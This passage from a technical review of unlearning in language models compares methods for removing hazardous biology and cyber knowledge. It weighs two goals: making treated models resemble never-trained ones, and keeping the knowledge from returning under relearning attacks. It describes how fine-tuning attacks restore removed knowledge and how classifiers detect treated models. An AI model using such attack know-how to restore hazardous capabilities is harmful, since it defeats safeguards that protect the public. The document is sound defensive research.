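Confidential disclosure also concentrates sensitive information. An auditor who works for several companies would hold their lists of dangerous topics and the models that still contain the knowledge, and would have to protect them at least as well as the companies do. Auditors may need different access for different tasks, since checking a filter's rules does not require the weights and running relearning tests may not require the complete list.

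The arrangement protects least when a developer releases the weights, because anyone can then examine the activations for signs of which topics are missing. A confidential list may not stay secret for long. But outsiders can also test the removal and compare their own measurement of how hard the knowledge is to recover with the developer's published figure.

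## Whether the two goals compete for research effort

Researchers who work on making treated models resemble never-trained ones have less time to make removal harder to undo. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if the resemblance is achievable, and it is smaller if the same work also makes removal durable.

### The same removal after different training histories

The removal methods that need the least compute train on the forget set alone. Yu, He and colleagues argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) that these methods cannot reliably match a reference model. Developers train language models in stages, such as pretraining, instruction-following and safety training, and the order of these stages affects the final weights. A method that uses only the finished model and the forget set has no information about that order.

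The proof concerns two linear regression models with more weights than training examples. Both learn from the same two datasets, but in opposite orders, and both then undergo the same gradient ascent on the forget set. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights at the start, the difference after t steps is

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\right)^{t}\Delta_0$$

where X contains the inputs of the k forget examples, I is the identity matrix and η is the step size. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget examples and leaves the rest alone. After enough steps, the average squared distance d between the two models' predictions on a test set satisfies

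$$d_t \ge C\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

where C and ρ are positive constants, so the gap grows exponentially.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts θx, the forget example has x = 1, and the learning rate η is 0.05. Each step of gradient ascent then multiplies the difference between the two models' weights by 1.1, so a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. Two models that are both close to the reference model must also be close to each other, so once these two have drifted far enough apart, at most one of them can match it.

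Gradient ascent ruins a language model if it runs too long, so the divergence would matter little if it appeared only after thousands of steps. Yu and colleagues therefore looked for it early on, in five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model by placing the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other three datasets in the same order. They then removed the refusals from all four versions with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO that doesn't need the original model.

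The results depended heavily on the order of training. In Llama 3.1 8B, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but only by 2.9 when it had learned them last. In the two largest models, the effect of removal on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20% between orders. Some versions that gave almost identical predictions before removal diverged afterward, so testing a model's answers beforehand would not have revealed the problem.

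Removal was usually slowest when the refusals had come last. This held for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. (The paper's text mentions one exception, but its results include two.)

The other three datasets always came in the same order, so leaving out the refusals gives the same reference model for all four versions. The experiment therefore largely avoids the objection, which a defender of indistinguishability might raise, that models with different training histories should have different reference models. The researchers did not measure which version came closest to the shared reference model.

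In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on safety, the researchers taught Llama 3.2 3B two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 prompts, along with a refusal, in six different orders. They then used gradient ascent to remove one of the wordings. In two of the six orders, the other wording also became less likely, but in the remaining four, only the targeted wording did. Training history can therefore affect whether a method removes an idea or only one wording of it, and someone working on a downloaded model may not know that history.

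These results do not show that indistinguishability is impossible. The theorem covers gradient ascent on linear models, and the experiments removed a style of answering the models had learned in fine-tuning, whereas hazardous knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use retain data, including RMU and most versions of NPO that researchers have applied to WMDP. They warn that such methods may need more retain data as the data becomes more complex, which would make a close match harder to achieve.

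### What a model would have to remember

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) argue in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that the obstacle is more basic than the choice of algorithm. Two different datasets can produce exactly the same trained model but require different models after the same deletion.

A simple classifier might store the lowest value labelled positive and use it as a boundary. If one dataset has positive examples at 3 and 5, and another has them at 3 and 9, both produce a boundary of 3. Retraining without the example at 3 moves the boundary to 5 in the first case and 9 in the second. A method that receives only the model and the example to delete gets the same inputs in both cases, so it cannot match retraining in both.

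Radić and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on ε, the margin in definitions of certified removal. (They use Rényi divergence, a related measure of distance.) Suppose n datasets give the same trained model but n clearly different retrained ones. The removal method produces the same distribution of outputs for all n, so it gives at least one of the correct results with probability no more than 1/n. Retraining would give that result almost every time, so e^ε must be at least about n. With 20 such datasets, ε is at least about 3, enough for a tester to tell a treated model from a retrained one 95% of the time. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, no fixed value of ε works for every dataset and deletion unless the method makes the model useless.

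The trained model can avoid this problem by storing more about its data. If the boundary classifier learns from 1,000 examples drawn from a million possible values, it ordinarily stores about 10 bits of information about them. To handle any request to delete up to 100 examples, it would need to store on the order of 100 times as much, or roughly 1,000 bits.

Storing information in a model to support later deletions can, in principle, conflict with durability, because an attacker may be able to extract it. A company that trained the model itself can avoid this conflict by keeping the training data outside the model and using it during removal. People removing knowledge from a model they downloaded usually can't do this. For them, the two papers suggest that pursuing a close match using only the forget set is a poor use of effort.

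### Methods that aim at natural answers

Much current work has the more modest aim of making a treated model answer sensibly when asked about the removed subject. One approach is to train the model to say "I don't know". Another, used in Gu and colleagues' ReVa, is to redirect the model's activations so that it declines more consistently.

Such answers are clear to users, but a model never trained on the forget set would not produce them. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) object in *Forget What Comes Next* that a prescribed refusal teaches the model a new behaviour, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary data can undo learned refusals. Their own method, PINT, is designed to make the model's activations uninformative about the words that come next in the forget set, without prescribing an answer.

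PINT measures this with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC:

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

Here m is the number of positions in a batch of forget text. For every pair of positions, K records how similar the model's final-layer activations are, and L records whether the next token is the same. H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. HSIC is high when positions with the same next token also have similar activations, which is what a model needs in order to predict the text. It is zero when the two are independent. PINT minimises

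$$\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC} + \ell_r$$

where ℓ_r penalises changes to activations on the retain set and λ sets how strongly the model forgets.

Shkabrii and colleagues prove that HSIC limits how much of the forget text a model can still predict:

$$\mathrm{EM} - \mathrm{EM}_{\perp} \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$$

EM is the share of forget tokens that the model predicts correctly. EM⊥ is the share it would get right if each correct token were replaced with a random one from the forget set, which accounts for lucky guesses at common words such as "was". C measures how irregularly predictions depend on activations. If C does not grow, reducing HSIC to a quarter of its value halves the limit. In the experiments, C never grew enough to cancel the fall in HSIC.

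RMU also makes activations uninformative, by sending them all to the same point, but it removes more knowledge than necessary. In one test, a model learned the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people and then had to forget the occupations of 256 of them. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on occupations close to chance, but RMU reduced accuracy on university subjects from 99% to 19%, while PINT left it at 97%. A method as precise as PINT might spare ordinary virology, though questions with eight possible one-word answers are much simpler than a scientific field.

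PINT lowered Llama 3 70B's score on the WMDP cyber questions, which test hazardous knowledge, from 53.0% to 27.6%, while its MMLU score fell only from 75.2% to 75.0%. At moderate strength, PINT can produce natural answers. When asked about the parents of one of TOFU's invented authors, the original model correctly gave the father's occupation as florist, a retrained model gave doctor, and the PINT model gave actor. Other answers at moderate strength were gibberish, and at high strength the model mostly returned nothing.

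Shkabrii and colleagues also tested whether PINT removes statistical traces of individual training examples. They used a 2.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had added random noise to some of its pretraining inputs. A tester who knows the noise can check whether it lines up with the model's gradients, which should happen only by chance if the model never trained on that noise. For 48 of these inputs, PINT made the noise undetectable while the model kept 91% of its original performance on clean text, compared with 63% for the best rival method.

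These results together support only limited conclusions. The noise test, like membership inference, looks for traces of the removed examples and would not reveal signs that someone had applied a removal method. A PINT model could pass it and still be easy to detect with classifiers like those Chen and colleagues trained to recognise RMU and NPO. The noise test and the WMDP tests also used different models, and no relearning attack followed either of them. The closest test of durability used a simple classifier, trained on ordinary text, to read forgotten tokens from the activations. It recovered fewer tokens after PINT than after the other methods, but only on TOFU, and a decoder trained on part of the forget set would be a harder test.

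### Methods that aim to resist relearning

Sharpness-aware training removes the knowledge and aims for weights where small changes in any direction would not undo the removal, since an attacker's fine-tuning begins with small changes. Invariance methods are meant to produce a removal that later fine-tuning on other tasks does not disturb.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation of why relearning is so fast. The researchers analysed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and ranked directions by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. Removal methods mainly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change that relearning reverses in direction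 k is

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 2% in the second.

The proposed method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions before calculating the forget loss, so that training acts on the minor ones. The researchers combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the output of parts of each layer away from its original direction. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025, removes widely shared directions from each weight update.

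The relearning test, from Deeb and Roger, retrains the model on four-fifths of the removed facts and tests it on the rest. The table shows biology results for Llama 3.1 8B and PINT's cyber result for the larger model. The last column shows how accurately Chen and colleagues' classifier recognised a treated Llama 3.1 8B from its answers to unrelated exam questions, where guessing gives 50%. Those figures come from separate runs of NPO and RMU. A dash means the quantity was not measured.

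| Method | MMLU | Hazard questions | After relearning | Recognised as treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 64.0% | – | – |
| NPO | 51.9% | 25.9% | 66.7% | 99.7% |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 53.4% | 29.2% | 61.9% | – |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 79% |
| RMU, sharpness-aware | 51.9% | 27.2% | 49.0% | – |
| RMU with CIR | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% | – |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% | – |
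| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% | – |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, sharpness-aware | 64.9% | 25.9% | 31.4% | – |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% | – |
| PINT (Llama 3 70B, cyber) | 75.0% | 27.6% | – | – |

NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking alone each score about 25% to 30% on the hazard questions, but their scores rise again after the attack. The combination with MCU stays near chance even then. The PINT row is not directly comparable, because its biology results use a filtered subset of WMDP and measure the average probability the model gives to the right answer.

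That subset contains only 144 biology questions, and the relearning score is based on about 29 of them. A difference of three percentage points, such as MCU's advantage over CIR alone, could easily be due to chance. On the cyber questions, CIR did better with sharpness-aware training than with MCU, scoring 28.5% after relearning compared with 31.6%. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the explanation than for this method. When the researchers subtracted other directions instead of the dominant ones, the cyber score after relearning rose to about 37%.

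The formula also implies that minor directions will eventually recover, after perhaps 100 times as many steps, and Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker can run a great many steps. The researchers reply that minor directions hold details specific to each example, which training on related text cannot reconstruct no matter how long it runs. Their longest attack ran for 100 passes over a small dataset, so this reply is still largely theoretical. Attacks at a broad range of learning rates, like those Rosati and colleagues ran, would be a useful further test.

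### Trade-offs within a single method

There is a technical trade-off if making a model harder to retrain requires making it less like the reference model, or if making it more like the reference model requires making it easier to retrain. The trade-off is unavoidable once a model's weights match the reference model's, because any change that adds resistance to relearning then also makes the two models differ.

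Models treated with current methods such as NPO and RMU still relearn hazardous material far faster than a reference model that never saw it. Slowing their relearning therefore brings them closer to the reference model in at least this respect, which supporters of either goal should welcome.

The results for CIR suggest that more precise removal can help with both goals. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking raised the MMLU score from 58.7% to 64.8% and lowered the biology score after relearning from 58.8% to 29.7%. Less damage to other subjects makes a model more like the reference, and slower relearning makes the removal more durable. However, MMLU is only a rough guide to how closely a model resembles the reference, because a model can keep its general knowledge and still respond strangely to hazardous questions.

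The two goals also show signs of conflict. MLP Breaking with CIR scored 22.1% on the biology questions and 20.2% on the cyber ones, below the 25% expected from guessing. If this is more than chance variation, the model has learned to avoid right answers, which would not be expected from a model that never saw the material. PINT's strongest settings replace fluent answers with empty ones, so a developer who wants natural answers has to use a weaker setting. It is unknown whether unlearning at the stronger settings would also last longer under relearning.

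The two goals conflict most clearly when a developer pursues natural answers by leaving the knowledge in place. GapVeil does this by having the original model write every answer. Developers can keep making such a system's answers more natural without making any progress on removing the knowledge.

None of these experiments measures the trade-off directly. A direct test would fix the method and computing budget, vary the weight given to resemblance and to resistance, and measure both properties on the same models. Measuring resemblance requires a reference model retrained without the hazardous data, so the experiment would have to start with models small enough to retrain. If the settings that gave the most resistance also made the models easiest to distinguish from the reference, that would be evidence of a technical trade-off. If one setting did best on both, choosing between the goals would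 matter much less for that method.

### Competition for compute and attention

The two goals can compete for researchers' time even if a single model can meet both. Supporters of durable removal worry that researchers optimise for what the benchmarks measure. WMDP, TOFU and MUSE test a treated model as it is, so researchers can report excellent results on all three without trying to train the knowledge back in.

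Shkabrii and colleagues compared PINT with six other methods on eight benchmarks, using about 2,400 settings and 2,000 hours on high-end processors, but did not include a relearning attack. They also found that results can depend heavily on the measure. On MUSE's news articles, PINT reached the retrained model's level of word-for-word forgetting while keeping 91% of the original model's utility. On questions about facts in the articles, no method reached the retrained model's level without losing at least a third of the original model's utility. A benchmark that measured only exact wording would have rewarded work on the easier problem.

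The computing required explains only part of this. Attacking all 2,400 settings at five learning rates, the number Rosati and colleagues used, would take 12,000 more training runs. But a researcher could attack only the best setting of each method, which would take 35 runs per benchmark for seven methods. This shortcut might miss a setting that scores slightly worse at first but lasts much longer, but it would still catch removal that a few dozen training steps can undo. Making relearning attacks a standard part of benchmarks would therefore shift effort towards durability with a moderate amount of extra computing.

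Some work on durable removal also neglects indistinguishability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports relearning for every method it compares but does not test whether anyone could recognise the treated models. Two papers cannot show how a field divides its time, and neither contains figures on funding or staff. Showing that work on indistinguishability has drawn resources away from durable removal would require broader evidence, such as a count of papers by the tests they report or a record of the proposals funders rejected. Stopping work on one goal would not necessarily free its resources for the other, because companies that receive deletion requests have their own reasons to fund privacy research.

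Some work serves both goals, which is the best reply to the worry that they compete. Filtering the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, produces something close to a reference model and also slows relearning. UNDO's distillation came close to the durability of retraining in small experiments. Researchers can use small reference models both to judge how closely a treated model resembles them and to measure how much of a head start it has kept in relearning.

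That reply is most convincing for a company that trains its own models and can decide what goes into them. Filtering training data doesn't help with a model that already exists, and distilling a large model takes a lot of compute. Researchers who work on other people's models are mostly left with fine-tuning methods, where time spent making answers fluent may well reduce the time spent testing whether the knowledge comes back.
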